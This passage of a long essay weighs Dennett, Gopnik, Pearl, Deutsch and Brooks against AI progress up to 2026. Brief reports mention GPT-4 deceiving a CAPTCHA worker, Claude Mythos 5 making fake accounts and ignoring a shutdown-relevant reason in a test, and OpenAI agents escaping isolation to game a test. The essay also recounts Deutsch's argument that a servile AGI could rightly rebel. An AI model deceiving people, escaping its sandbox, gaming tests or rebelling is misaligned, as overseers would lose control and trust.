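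The difference between Dennett and Chalmers affects how easy Dennett's advice is to follow. In The Spectator Australia's *Daniel Dennett's last interview* (2024), Dennett describes many streams of content in the brain competing for influence. A person can remember, report and act on the winning stream, and Dennett thinks consciousness is nothing more than this. Engineers who accept this account can check whether a system they are building works this way. If Chalmers is right that no description of what a system does explains why it has experiences, they might build a conscious machine without knowing it.

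Chalmers's argument for superintelligence does not require AI to be conscious or ambitious, since people could use each tool to design a better one. Refusing to build artificial persons would not stop this process. Dennett was probably right that dangerous dependence on simpler systems would come first, but that dependence would add to the danger of superintelligence, because a society that cannot manage without its AI will find it hard to stop improving it.

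### Counterfeit people

In 2019, forgery was one of several worries for Dennett. He wrote that AI would soon fake recordings well enough to end the brief "Age of Photographic Evidence", and that it takes much less effort to destroy a reputation for credibility than to protect one. After ChatGPT's release, he said in Tufts Now's *Daniel Dennett’s Been Thinking About Thinking—and AI* (2023) that large language models were "largely unanticipated, certainly by me", and that he was now giving almost all his energy to the danger.

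He had just published an essay in *The Atlantic* on what he called counterfeit people, programs that pass for human online. According to Daily Nous' *Dennett on AI*, he considered them "the most dangerous artifacts in human history" and wanted to outlaw both making them and passing them on. The comparison with money explains why. Suppose a bank earns 100 pounds from each genuine video call with a customer and loses 20,000 pounds to each fake. Out of 1,000 calls, only 10 are fakes, and the staff cannot tell which:

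990 × 100 − 10 × 20,000 = −101,000 pounds

A small share of fakes can destroy trust in everything that resembles them. The bank will stop accepting video calls, and the 990 honest customers will lose the service too.

Dennett told Tufts Now that software can evolve because it copies itself accurately and mutates fast. Darwin had seen that people domesticate animals by controlling their reproduction, and Dennett feared that AI was going feral, like pigs that escape from a farm. As evidence, he said that GPT-4 had claimed to be visually impaired to trick a human into solving a test designed to keep bots out. He presented this as an escape from control, but testers had given the model its task. In 2023 people still chose which models to copy, so it was premature to call software feral. But people tend to copy the programs they enjoy using, and those programs may not be good for them.

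Schliesser (2023), in *Counterfeit digital persons*, notes that Dennett had become scathing about an AI community that included many of his admirers. A reader of Daily Nous used Dennett's intentional stance against him. Roughly, Dennett holds that a thing has beliefs whenever it is useful to treat it as having them, so it is hard to see what is counterfeit about a program that people can treat this way. One answer, from the contract argument, is that people expect a caller to take responsibility for what they say, and there may be nobody behind a counterfeit person who will.

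Dennett never came to fear a machine takeover. He told The Spectator Australia that the idea of a conscious AI enslaving humanity made him "Yawn!" But he warned that without new laws people would lose the capacity for trust, which "could be the end of civilisation". He died on 19 April 2024 (Scientific American, *An Epitaph for Daniel Dennett, Philosopher of Consciousness*, 2024). Tufts Now's *Can AI Be Conscious?* (2025) reports that most of the experts at a symposium in his honour the next year agreed that conscious AI would not be a good thing.

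Dennett had been thinking of people who make fakes. In the British test of July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 itself created the false accounts that put pressure on a software maintainer. Lawmakers writing a law against counterfeiters would have to decide whether the offender was the developer or whoever was running the model.

### Agents, companions and authors in 2026

Dennett wrote in 2019 that AI systems were not agents, because reasons could not move them, and that it was important to keep them that way. Companies instead turned their models into agents, and by 2026 the leading models often finished software tasks that would take a skilled person a day.

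A programmer who has to approve every step can use only one tool at a time. If an agent can work alone for a day and she needs half an hour to check the result, she can supervise sixteen agents in eight hours. A firm that sticks to tools will struggle to compete with one that uses agents, so Dennett's own account of how options become obligatory explains why companies ignored his advice. Supervision on this scale also weakens his remedy of licensed operators, since a person who checks sixteen days' work in one day comes close to Church's figurehead, who signs enormous technical documents blindly.

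It is less clear whether these agents respond to reasons. Many models allowed a shutdown when told to, but Mythos 5 attacked just as often after learning that its target was a real outsider. Dennett wanted either a tool that does nothing by itself or a person who responds to reasons. This system acted on its own and ignored a reason that should have stopped it.

People also treated machines as friends. Gault (2026), in *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions*, reports a Gallup survey of more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries. A third had used AI as a companion, and about 93 per cent had at least one strong friendship in person, so most of those with an AI companion also had a human friend. Those who used AI as a friend reported more loneliness, but the survey cannot show whether AI made them lonelier or lonely people were more likely to seek out a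 chatbot. The experiment by Zhao and colleagues can show cause, but it mainly studied people who used AI for work.

Most users presumably know that their companion is a program, so "false advertising" does not quite describe this. If the intentional stance is as strong as Dennett says, telling them it is a program will make little difference. Crossmap News' *Global study finds a third of young people have an AI companion* (2026) reports another survey, which the organisation Young Life conducted in 11 countries. Most respondents who had a companion found it easier to confide in than some friends or relatives. That is understandable, since a program cannot be hurt or embarrassed. But it also cannot make a credible promise to keep a secret, because the secret's safety depends on the company that stores the conversation.

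The blog *Matemáticas y sus fronteras* reported that on 2 December 2026 Anthropic posted a five-page paper, with its model Claude as the author, that settles the invariant subspace problem, a decades-old question about operators on infinite-dimensional spaces. This result goes beyond what the machines in Dennett's essay could do, which could not "transcend their databases". *What does authorship mean in the age of AI?*, published in *Quanta Magazine* the previous month, describes the dispute over credit. Thousands of mathematicians have signed a declaration that reserves authorship for humans, while OpenAI signs its papers as a company.

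An author gets credit for a paper and answers for its mistakes. Claude cannot answer for mistakes in Dennett's sense because it has no career to lose, so OpenAI's practice fits his argument better. That hardly matters for this proof, since computer proof checkers accepted a formal version and nobody has to take the author's word for it. It matters more for a clinical trial, where readers have to trust that the patients existed and were measured, and a model that invented the results would lose nothing.

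## Alison Gopnik, Judea Pearl and David Deutsch: what learning machines lacked

Dennett urged people not to build artificial persons. Alison Gopnik, Judea Pearl and David Deutsch doubted that the methods of 2019 could even produce a humanlike mind. Gopnik thought programs did not learn the way children do, and Pearl thought they could not reason about causes. Deutsch thought training a machine towards a goal was the opposite of getting it to think.

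Daniel Kahneman's statement to the 2018 conference, published by Edge, is a good test for all three writers. He complained that claims about what AI cannot do become outdated almost at once. He also called the remark that AI doesn't know what it's talking about "trivial" if it refers to the present and "undefended" if it refers to the next thirty years or so. To defend such a claim, a sceptic has to explain why better versions of the same machine would fail too. Pearl and Deutsch both tried to do this, while Gopnik mostly described the programs of her day.

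### Gopnik's suspicious email

In *AIs Versus Four-Year-Olds*, Gopnik (2019) asks how a four-year-old can already know about animals, machines and what other people want, when all that reaches a person from the world is light on the retina and vibrations of air at the eardrum. The full text, published in Smithsonian magazine as *Will A.I. Ever Be Smarter Than a Four-Year-Old?*, describes two answers that philosophers have given since Plato and Aristotle, both of which programmers have turned into software.

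In Aristotle's answer, the learner works from the bottom up, starting with raw data and looking for patterns. A spam filter built this way takes millions of emails that people have labelled and finds which features occur together in the spam, such as mentions of Nigeria and a million dollars. Deep learning works from the bottom up, and so does reinforcement learning, in which a program repeats whatever earned it a reward.

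Plato's answer works from the top down. The learner already has abstract ideas, uses them to form a hypothesis, and works out what the data should look like if the hypothesis is right. Gopnik gives the example of an email she got from the editor of the *Journal of Clinical Biology*, asking to publish an article by her. It had none of the usual features of spam, but she knew that spammers exploit greed, that some legitimate journals charge their authors, and that her work is nothing like clinical biology. She guessed that the journal was a fake that wanted her money. She needed only this one example to form the hypothesis, which she could test by looking up the editor.

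Bottom-up programs need huge amounts of data and don't generalise far. One from DeepMind learned to play several Atari video games very well but failed completely at others that people find just as easy. Top-down programs can learn from very little data. Brenden Lake of New York University and his colleagues gave a program a general idea of how people draw characters, stroke by stroke. It recognised unfamiliar handwriting about as well as people do, and much better than a deep-learning program given the same data. But somebody has to build that knowledge in, and there are usually far too many possible hypotheses for a program to check.

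Gopnik adds that the bottom-up programs depended on people more than they seemed to. People chose the cat pictures on the web as good pictures of cats, and Google Translate reuses millions of human translations. She argues that children combine the strengths of both methods and go beyond them. Her grandson, for example, suggested that an adult who wants to be a child again should stop eating healthy vegetables, since they make children grow into adults. Children also experiment constantly through play, and they judge how far to trust what people tell them. She recommends giving machines curiosity and letting them act on the world.

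### Toddlers and a musical box

Much of Gopnik's evidence comes from a toy she calls a blicket detector, a box that lights up or plays music when someone puts the right objects on it. In *Toddlers Infer Higher-Order Relational Principles in Causal Learning* (2014), Walker and Gopnik used one to test whether toddlers can grasp the ideas "same" and "different". The box contained a wireless doorbell that the experimenter secretly operated by remote control.

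In their main experiment, 38 toddlers aged 18 to 30 months watched the experimenter put pairs of blocks on the box. For half of the children, identical blocks started the music and mismatched blocks did nothing, and for the other half it was the reverse. Each child saw two pairs that worked and two that failed, each twice. The experimenter then held out two new pairs on trays, one identical and one mismatched, and asked the child to pick the pair that would start the music. Because these blocks were new, remembering a colour or shape did not help.

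In each group, 15 of the 19 children chose correctly. A group of children who were guessing would do that well only about once in a hundred tries. The two groups saw the same kinds of blocks and mostly made opposite choices, so a preference for matching blocks cannot explain the result. Chimpanzees needed hundreds of trials with feedback, or training in symbols, to manage a similar task.

Gopnik's essay slightly overstates this result when it says that even eighteen-month-olds work out the principle "immediately". The children's ages started at eighteen months but averaged nearly 26, and about one child in five got it wrong. Walker and Gopnik also acknowledge that the toddlers may have linked the music to sameness by association, which is closer to bottom-up learning. According to *Relational Reasoning Across Cultures*, toddlers in China also succeed early, but American children get worse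 at the task by about the age of three, perhaps because they stop applying an idea they still have.

Older learners have a similar problem with another version of the toy. *Childhood as a solution to explore–exploit tensions* describes an experiment in which the box needed either a single block of the right kind or a combination of blocks. Children and adults both thought at first that a combination was less likely. When the evidence pointed to a combination, the children were much better at accepting it. The researchers later found the same pattern in Peru.

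Adults may do worse here because they have learned more. Suppose an adult at first gives the combination rule a 5 per cent chance, and a child gives it one in three. Both then see evidence that is ten times more likely if the rule is true. The adult's estimate rises to about 34 per cent and the child's to about 83 per cent. Both have reasoned correctly, but only the child now favours the right rule. In the Conversations with Tyler episode *Alison Gopnik on Childhood Learning, AI as a Cultural Technology*, Gopnik compared childhood to a search that begins with wild jumps and later settles into small adjustments. She thinks the abilities to explore and to get things done conflict, so, like Pinker, she doubts that there is a single thing called general intelligence.

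Gopnik thinks people should be scared of AI that controls weapons, but that natural stupidity can do far more damage than artificial intelligence. She sees little basis for either the apocalyptic or the utopian idea of machines replacing people. She writes that until someone solves the puzzle of learning, the best AI will be "unable to compete with the average human four-year-old".

Gopnik gives good reasons to think that the machines of 2019 were unlike children, but much weaker ones to think that a machine must be like a child before it can replace or endanger anyone. A machine that needs a million examples is a poor learner, but that is no handicap if its owner has a million examples. Deep Blue did not learn like a child and still beat the world chess champion.

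### Language models take the children's test

The first results supported Gopnik's view. *Comparing Machines and Children* (2023) describes testing Google's language model LaMDA on a range of children's tasks. LaMDA did worst on causal reasoning, where it tended to name the cause most common in written text, while the children relied on the evidence in front of them. The researchers suggested that this skill may require exploring the real world and perhaps "cannot simply be learned from language".

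Three years later Gopnik co-authored a tougher test, described in *Human Adults and LLMs as Scientists* (Samiei, Yiu and colleagues, 2026). It used an online machine with four objects, some of which were "nexioms". Under the OR rule any nexiom switched the machine on, and under the AND rule it needed all of them together. Players chose what to test, saw the result, and stopped when ready to name the nexioms and the rule. There are 16 possible sets of objects and two rules, making 32 hypotheses. A perfect experimenter who halved the possibilities every time would need five tests.

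These are the numbers who got both the objects and the rule exactly right:

| | AND rule | OR rule |
|---|---|---|
| Adults | 34 of 51 (67%) | 48 of 51 (94%) |
| GPT-5 | 22 of 24 (92%) | 24 of 24 (100%) |
| GPT-5-mini | 15 of 24 (63%) | 23 of 24 (96%) |
| DeepSeek Reasoner | 8 of 24 (33%) | 24 of 24 (100%) |
| DeepSeek Chat | 1 of 24 (4%) | 11 of 24 (46%) |

GPT-5 beat the average adult on the harder rule, and when it succeeded, it used slightly fewer tests than successful adults did (10.4 against 11.2). Samiei and colleagues emphasise that models still trail the best human explorers, who needed only 8.5. But the researchers selected those six people for getting everything right, so no model could have beaten them on accuracy.

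The study included no children, who might have done better than the adults. In *Learning Causal Overhypotheses through Exploration in Children and Computational Models* (2022), children who explored a similar machine took about 12.4 actions whichever rule applied, whereas the adults in the 2026 study ran 50% more tests when the AND rule applied. GPT-5's training data also presumably described blicket detectors, and renaming the device would have done little to hide the resemblance. Still, LaMDA must have been trained on some of the same literature, and it could hardly do the task. The study's result counts against the idea that a system trained mainly on text cannot learn causes from evidence.

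The same experiment supports Gopnik's view that people learn by acting. Under the AND rule, adults who ran their own tests identified the right objects 69 per cent of the time, compared with 45 per cent for adults who watched somebody else's tests. Adults who proposed tests but then saw the results of another person's tests were right only 12 per cent of the time.

She also seems to be right that machines learn differently from children. Researchers in the BabyLM project train language models on the amount and kind of language that a child might hear. Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon (2026) review this work in *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* and report that realistic data makes little difference to the models' scores on the usual tests of grammar. They take this as a sign that children and models compute differently, but warn that the studies rest on large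 assumptions. But Gopnik wrongly expected the difference to hold machines back for longer than it did.

### Pearl's three levels

Pearl, a computer scientist at the University of California, Los Angeles, became known in the 1980s for Bayesian networks, which let machines revise their beliefs as evidence comes in. Quanta Magazine's *To Build Truly Intelligent Machines, Teach Them Cause and Effect* (2018) quotes him as saying that deep learning's achievements "amount to just curve fitting", like drawing a line through a cloud of points. In his essay for Brockman, "The Limitations of Opaque Learning Machines", he argues that no amount of curve fitting will produce human-level intelligence.

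Pearl's argument depends on three levels of question. The lowest level, seeing, covers what we can infer about one fact from another. The second, doing, covers what will happen if we act. The highest, imagining, covers counterfactuals, which are claims about what would have happened if something had been different. Answers to questions at one level are not enough to answer questions at the level above.

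A hospital's records show why. Half the patients have a mild form of an illness and half a severe form. The treatment helps both groups:

| | Recover with treatment | Recover without treatment | Share whom doctors treat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 90% | 80% | 20% |
| Severe | 50% | 40% | 80% |

Doctors give the treatment mainly to the sickest people. Of those who receive it, 20 per cent are mild cases and 80 per cent severe, and among the rest the proportions are the other way round. Someone who looks only at who got better will therefore see this:

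recovery among the treated = (0.2 × 90%) + (0.8 × 50%) = 58%

recovery among the untreated = (0.8 × 80%) + (0.2 × 40%) = 72%

The treatment looks harmful. But a doctor wants to know what would happen if she gave it to everybody or to nobody, and in either case half of her patients would be mild and half severe:

recovery if doctors treat everyone = (0.5 × 90%) + (0.5 × 50%) = 70%

recovery if doctors treat no one = (0.5 × 80%) + (0.5 × 40%) = 60%

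Besides more detailed records, the doctor needed to know that the illness was already mild or severe before she chose the treatment. Suppose instead that doctors choose patients at random and that the treatment itself makes the illness severe in 80 per cent of cases, against 20 per cent without it. The records would be identical, but the right figures would be 58 and 72 per cent, and nobody should take the treatment. A program that only fits the records therefore cannot determine which advice is right. Pearl wants machines to have a model, a sort of road map that shows what affects what.

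Imagining needs more still. Anna had a severe case, received the treatment and recovered. Would she have recovered without it? Even perfect experiments on severe patients would tell us only that 50 per cent recover with treatment and 40 per cent without. At least two kinds of treatment fit those figures:

| Of 100 severe patients | Treatment that harms nobody | Treatment that helps some and harms others |
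|---|---|---|
| Recover either way | 40 | 0 |
| Recover only with treatment | 10 | 50 |
| Recover only without treatment | 0 | 40 |
| Never recover | 50 | 10 |

In both columns, Anna is one of the 50 patients who recover with treatment. The chance that she would have recovered without it is 80 per cent in the first column and zero in the second. To choose between the columns, someone has to know how the treatment works in individual patients.

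Pearl believes this sort of imagination made humans powerful. Evolution took millions of years to give eagles their eyesight, while people built eyeglasses and telescopes in barely a thousand. He compares deep learning to Babylonian astronomy and concludes that opaque machines may get us "to Babylon, but not to Athens". Although the Babylonians predicted the sky more accurately than the Greeks could, the Greeks were asking what the world was like. They came up with wild pictures of tubes full of fire, but one of them, Eratosthenes, also worked out the circumference of the Earth.

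### How a machine can get round Pearl's barrier

Pearl's claim meets Kahneman's challenge better than most, because the hospital example would defeat a program of any size. *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* (Pearl, 2018) lists seven tasks that he says such systems cannot do. But his barrier stops only a machine that has nothing except observations and no information about where they came from. A machine can get round it by running experiments, as GPT-5 did with the nexioms, or by reading. A language model that has learned from medical writing that doctors treat the sickest patients first can supply the assumption that the hospital's records leave out.

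This means that machines can learn a good deal of other people's causal knowledge by curve fitting, if they are trained on enough books. Such knowledge may fail where the books are wrong or leave something out, which is roughly what happened to LaMDA. None of this refutes Pearl's claim that machines need models as well as data. The nexiom test also went no further than Pearl's second level, since it included no questions about what would have happened otherwise.

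Pearl predicted what AI would be able to do more accurately than how it would gain those abilities. In a newspaper essay marking the publication of *The Book of Why* in 2018, Pearl and Mackenzie expected that once researchers combined data with causal reasoning, AI would plan actions it had never seen, apply what it had learned to new situations, and explain itself in terms of cause and effect. By 2026 language models could do all three to some extent, though their explanations do not always accurately reflect how they reached an answer. Most of their developers had not built in the kind of causal models Pearl recommends.

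Pearl was also wrong to predict that if robots were as opaque as AlphaGo, people could not hold "a meaningful conversation" with them and would have to retrain them after every slight change in the task. Language models are at least as opaque as AlphaGo, yet people talk to them every day and give them new tasks in plain English. His worry about faults has held up better, because when such a system goes wrong, its owners often still can't tell whether the cause is the program, the method or a change in the world.

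In *Radical Empiricism and Machine Learning Research* (2021), Pearl restated the dispute as one between fitting data and interpreting it, and called for a balance between the two. He wrote the paper before ChatGPT was released, so it does not address the point about books.

### Deutsch's disobedient machine

Gopnik and Pearl thought that researchers could add what was missing, but Deutsch (2019), in *Beyond Reward and Punishment*, thinks researchers were going in the wrong direction. To copy someone who cuts a groove in wood and packs it with kindling, a child has to realise that the person wants a fire. Nobody can see a purpose, so the child guesses, finds fault with the guess and tries another. Deutsch takes this account from the philosopher Karl Popper and applies it to all knowledge. He thinks the Bayesian methods in Gopnik's essay are not enough, because they choose among guesses and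 cannot come up with new ones. Gopnik partly agrees, since she says we have "almost no idea" how children come up with them.

Deutsch thinks an AGI would be a person, because it would create explanations as people do. He contrasts it with chess programs, which programmers have improved since 1948 by confining them ever more tightly to moves that are likely to win. An AGI could play chess, but it might prefer an interesting game to a winning one, invent a new game or refuse to play. Deutsch thinks these possibilities are part of thinking, so a training method that removes them cannot lead to AGI. Ordinary programs fit an old joke name for computers, TOM (Totally Obedient Moron), but he wants a DATA ("Disobedient Autonomous Thinking Application").

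So nobody could specify in advance what such a machine should produce, or prove what it will never think. Deutsch even expects testing during its development to do harm, as he believes testing does in children's education.

He supports this with a theory of prehistory. Early humans could think, yet for hundreds of thousands of years they invented almost nothing. Deutsch believes that their cultures used reward and punishment to make every child repeat what the elders did, until adults "had in effect been reduced to AIs". He therefore expects a mind under such control to stagnate rather than turn the planet into paper clips. The theory has little direct evidence, since nobody recorded how those children grew up, and small populations might also explain the slow progress. Deutsch grants that population size matters but points out that ancient Athens outdid the rest of the world at the time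 despite its small population.

Deutsch bases his advice on safety on his definition of an AGI as a person. If an AGI is a person, he argues, then a machine that serves human preferences, as Russell wants, is a slave and would be morally entitled to rebel. He thinks people should give AGIs full rights and bring them up as members of an open society. Dennett argues that robots are too invulnerable to punish. Deutsch replies that a robot must share its possessions, including its hardware, with any copy it runs, and that courts could fine it. He also denies that fear of punishment is the main reason people keep their promises.

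Deutsch dismisses the fear that AGIs would outclass us. He counts the brain as a universal computer, and any universal computer can do what any other can, given enough time and memory. This is true but not very comforting. If a program uses a trillion simple operations to write one word, a person doing one operation a second with pencil and paper would need about 32,000 years to reproduce it. Deutsch says that technology will equalise speed and memory for humans. Perhaps it will, but the theory of computation doesn't guarantee that this will happen in time.

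Developers ignored Deutsch and used more reinforcement learning, and their machines became more general. He had written that the more anyone forces creativity into a single-minded channel, the worse it copes with unforeseen difficulties. Yet the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face found a way round their isolation. They fit neither of his types, because they disobeyed, but breaking rules to find out how a test is marked is hardly the disobedience of a free mind. If Deutsch replied that they were still only AIs, he would have to accept that a machine can be disobedient and dangerous without being a person. His proposal of rights and a good upbringing does not address that danger.

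### What machines could do by late 2026

The ARC-AGI-3 test comes close to what Gopnik asked for. It puts the player in small, game-like environments without instructions, and the player has to explore to discover the rules and the goal. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched it in March 2026, people could solve every environment and the leading AI models scored under 1 per cent. Mowshowitz reported in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* that Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 79 per cent by November. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3 per cent on the same standard setup, and 100 per cent on a setup adapted for OpenAI's models.

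The difference between Astra's two scores suggests that some of the skill still comes from what people build around the model. All of this also happened on a screen, whereas Gopnik's toddlers handled physical blocks. Even so, a claim made in March that AI could not explore an unfamiliar world would have been out of date within eight months, about as fast as Kahneman had warned.

Gopnik had meanwhile changed how she described AI. In October 2025 she told the economist Tyler Cowen, the host of Conversations with Tyler, that large models are a cultural technology, like writing, print or libraries, which gives people access to what other people have thought. She had set out this view in *Science* with the political scientist Henry Farrell and the sociologist James Evans. Asked about models that outperform lawyers, she replied, "Who knows more, you or the UC Berkeley library?" She seems to consider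 such technologies important all the same. Print changed the world, she said, whereas another kitten won't change it much, even though a kitten is an intelligent agent.

The John Templeton Foundation, in an article on her work, distinguishes imitation (learning what others already know) from innovation (finding out something new). A cultural technology would be good at imitation. Cowen objected that the newest models reason, prove theorems and solve economics problems he has just invented. Gopnik answered that they have found statistical patterns in how people write out their reasoning and reproduce those patterns elsewhere. She said she would be impressed if they designed experiments that revealed something nobody around them knew, and pointed to robotics, where machines lag far behind two-year-olds. But she also said, "We'll actually see what happens."

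In October 2026, Jaffe and Sherburn reported in *TasteVal* that Claude Opus 5.5 chose experiments for eight open-ended AI research tasks and used computing power 2.3 times as efficiently as the best human expert on each. This is quite close to what Gopnik had asked for, although the experiments were on software.

The mathematical results are even harder to reconcile with Gopnik's comparison of AI models to libraries, because no library contained them. The Jacobian conjecture says, roughly, that if a set of polynomial formulas stretches every small region of space by the same factor, another set of polynomial formulas can undo it. By July 2026 an AI model had helped find a three-dimensional counterexample. The mathematician Terence Tao noted in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* that anyone can check it very quickly, but that a brute-force search would have been highly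 unlikely to find it. In October OpenAI released an AI's proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how hard it is to find approximate answers to certain problems. Aaronson reports in *The Mathocalypse* that Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof uses a completely new construction. Gopnik can still say that the models recombined what mathematicians had written, though mathematicians also build on earlier work in this way.

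Deutsch's own account of mathematics makes it harder for him to dismiss these proofs as calculation. He says in nav.al's *Deutsch Files III* that mathematics differs from other fields only in its subject matter, which is necessary truth. In his view, mathematicians make conjectures about it and create knowledge the same way people do in any other field. By that standard, a machine that thinks up a new construction has done something he thought only people could do.

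He might reply that a proof can be correct without explaining anything. Twenty-five Fields Medal winners made a related complaint in September, that solving famous problems is only a proxy for understanding. This is a fair criticism of the race between companies, but it is less convincing about a proof whose new idea a specialist can recognise and describe. He might also say that people chose the problems, and that a real AGI would choose its own. That is true of most of this work, but then his claim is about independence instead of ability.

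Mathematics is also unusually well suited to the method Deutsch rejects, because a computer can check a proof line by line. This gives a program the fixed, testable measure of success that he said an AGI could not have. The proofs show that a machine trained on such measures can be creative where they exist, but they are much weaker evidence about work for which nobody can write the test beforehand, such as deciding which question is worth asking.

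## Rodney Brooks and Daniel Hillis: the systems already beyond our control

Rodney Brooks and Daniel Hillis write about the dangers of systems that already existed in 2019. Brooks writes about insecure software and the companies that exploit its users. Hillis writes about states and corporations, which he calls the first machine intelligences. Neither argument depends on AGI, so a reader can accept both and still doubt that superintelligence is near or even possible.

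### Brooks's two threats

Brooks, a former director of MIT's computer science laboratory who has founded several robot companies, contributed "The Inhuman Mess Our Machines Have Gotten Us Into". In Brockman's draft, Brooks argues that Wiener thought about the world in continuous quantities, as a physicist does, whereas modern computers came from the digital ideas of Alan Turing and John von Neumann. Wiener expected machines to give some people a new way to command others, but he did not expect software to approach the complexity of living things or to catch something like their diseases.

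In 1945 von Neumann proposed a computer that keeps its instructions and its data in the same memory. Suppose a programmer reserves 16 places for a user's name, and the next places in memory hold instructions. If someone types 20 characters and the program does not check the length, the last four overwrite instructions. An attacker who chooses those four carefully can make the computer do what he wants. This is a buffer overrun, and Brooks compares it to a virus that inserts its DNA into a cell. Brooks blames the race to exploit chips whose power doubled every two years. Software companies in that race abandoned the care and certification that other engineers practise. Power grids, trains, banks, pensions and voting systems now depend on their software.

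Defenders also have the harder job, because an attacker needs only one hole. If an organisation runs 1,000 programs and each is 99.9 per cent likely to be free of serious holes, the chance that all of them are is

0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 37 per cent

The other threat Brooks describes comes from programs that keep data about their users. Early programs took an input, returned an answer and stopped. A web browser can fetch the page a user wants while secretly recording the request, comparing it with earlier ones and sending a company an updated profile of the user. Companies combine such records with payments, posts and locations, and sell what they infer. Users agree to this in contracts they don't understand, giving up rights they would never concede to another person face to face. Some governments use the same methods to suppress dissent.

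Brooks thinks the systems already beyond our control may be worse than Wiener's worst fears. In one respect they are worse than the governing machine in Wiener's first warning, because that machine would at least have had a recognisable ruler behind it. Nobody decided that software should be insecure, and people crave the services that exploit them. But nothing in Brooks's essay is as bad as Wiener's example of a machine in charge of nuclear war.

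In two sentences, he calls for engineering, legislation and, above all, moral leadership, but he doesn't say who should lead. This is a weak remedy, since a company that stops to check its code may lose to one that doesn't. Dennett's proposal in the same book to make developers pay for hidden flaws would change that incentive.

### His separate doubts about superintelligence

Penguin's advertising listed Brooks among those who disagree with Russell about the existential threat, but his essay for the book does not discuss superintelligence. He had discussed it earlier in Brooks (2017), where he wrote that AGI was possible in principle but much further off than most pundits thought, and that people might not be clever enough to build it. He noted that no program could yet understand a one-page program as well as a student could after a month of classes. He also noted that biologists had known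 the wiring of a worm's 302 neurons for about thirty years, yet a project to simulate the worm was not yet half finished.

He also complained that people credit future AI with unlimited powers, which makes their claims impossible to refute. If someone showed Isaac Newton an iPhone, Newton wouldn't understand how it worked, so he wouldn't know its limits. He might think it would work forever, as a prism does, or that it could turn lead into gold.

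The comparison with Newton is a good warning against treating AI as magic, but a machine with limits can still be dangerous. The evidence about worms mattered little because developers did not need to copy a nervous system. The remark about one-page programs was fair in 2017, but by October 2026 AI was writing most of Google DeepMind's production code.

Brooks dismisses the hope of proving AI safe, because large teams cannot prove even a 1,000-line program secure against hackers after years of work. This does not alarm him, since people lived with horses for thousands of years without proving any theorems about them. But horses cannot look for security holes in software, and his own example is a reason to worry about any machine that is good at finding them.

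### The outages of November 2026

Such machines existed by the time a run of failures hit American companies and agencies in November 2026. Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes*, an Associated Press story, list the main ones:

| Date | What failed | Cause given |
|---|---|---|
| 11 November | Microsoft's email and workplace tools | Partly a hidden defect in a network fix from the summer |
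| 13 November | The Federal Aviation Administration's network, which grounded flights nationwide for over four hours | A malfunction |
| 16 November | Payments at JPMorgan Chase | A software bug |
| 17 November | Apple's App Store and music service | An internal update |
| 17 November | A classified network at the National Security Agency (NSA) | Security patches |

The government and the companies said they had no evidence that the failures were connected or that a cyberattack caused them. Microsoft added that AI had not caused its outage. Hackers broke into an unclassified CIA system, but that was a separate incident. The month's events are therefore better evidence for Brooks's point about how much people depend on fragile software than for his fear of "vicious attacks". Venki Ramakrishnan, a Nobel Prize-winning biologist, describes a smaller failure of the same kind in his essay for the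 book. When British Airways' computers went down at Heathrow, the airline could not fly, even though the planes, pilots, passengers and air-traffic controllers were all ready.

AI contributed indirectly. It had recently helped find serious flaws in PHP, a language used by websites worldwide, and a security company had used it to help find another in Java. Organisations rushed to install patches before hackers could exploit the flaws. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, said that some systems, including some at the NSA, did not restart properly after the PHP patches.

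A simple calculation shows why AI makes people hurry. Suppose a rushed patch has a 2 per cent chance of causing an outage that costs 1 million dollars. A week of testing cuts that to 0.5 per cent, but leaves the system open to a break-in that would cost 10 million. The expected costs are:

| Chance of a break-in during the week | Patch at once | Test for a week first |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | $20,000 | $5,000 + $10,000 = $15,000 |
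| 1% | $20,000 | $5,000 + $100,000 = $105,000 |

It is better to test patches before installing them when hackers are slow, but once hackers also have AI that finds flaws, it is better to patch at once and accept more outages. If thousands of organisations make that choice in the same week, some will fail at about the same time without any common attacker. But only the NSA's failure has a known link to such patches, so this does not explain the whole cluster.

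Brooks wrote that none of this would get fixed soon. AI may eventually prove him wrong, since it can help remove old flaws as well as find them, but in 2026 the repairs were themselves causing trouble. His worry about programs that remember has become more serious, because people type out their problems in full to a chatbot, while in a browser their interests had to be inferred from the pages they opened.

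### Brooks marks his own predictions

On 1 January 2018 Brooks published dated predictions about self-driving cars, robotics and AI, and human spaceflight, and promised to score them every year until 2050. In his eighth review, *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, Brooks (2026) judged that they had "held up pretty well" and were slightly too optimistic overall, although many readers had thought him a pessimist. He answers "No and yes" to whether he foresaw language models. He had expected the field to agree on its next big thing between 2023 and 2027, and thought the key paper already existed, but he had no idea what it would be.

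Later in the year, in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, Brooks (2026) scored seven more predictions early and left 19 open. For example, he had said electric cars would not reach 30 per cent of American sales before 2027, and in 2025 they made up less than 8.5 per cent. He had also said no robot would carry parcels from the van to inside the front door before 2028, and he now expects it to take much longer.

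In most of these predictions, Brooks says that something will happen "no earlier than" a certain year. He calls the one about electric cars both "solid" and "probably wildly optimistic". Both can be true because such a prediction fails only if the technology arrives early. His record is therefore good evidence that he was not too gloomy about robots and cars, but little evidence of whether he knew when they would come.

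Waymo's driverless taxis are the hardest case. Brooks predicted that no major American city would have a driverless taxi service between arbitrary points before 2032. Most passengers would say Waymo already provides one. He disagrees, because people in a control centre advise the cars and gig workers go out to shut doors that passengers leave open. He does count services that use remote operators when he scores another prediction, that driverless taxis would not reach 50 cities before 2028, but counting them does not worsen his score there.

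A power cut in San Francisco in December 2025 showed that Waymo's human helpers matter. The cars could treat a dead traffic light as a stop sign, but they sometimes asked a person to confirm. With thousands of lights out, the requests piled up and waiting cars blocked junctions. One failed system had disabled another, which fits the argument of Brooks's essay in *Possible Minds* quite well.

Brooks predicts that in the decade to 2036, developers will surround language models with mechanisms to keep them "boxed in", and that the arms races will be over those mechanisms. He was thinking mainly of models that invent legal citations. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents got around their isolation, which makes his prediction look more plausible, but for a different reason than the one he gave.

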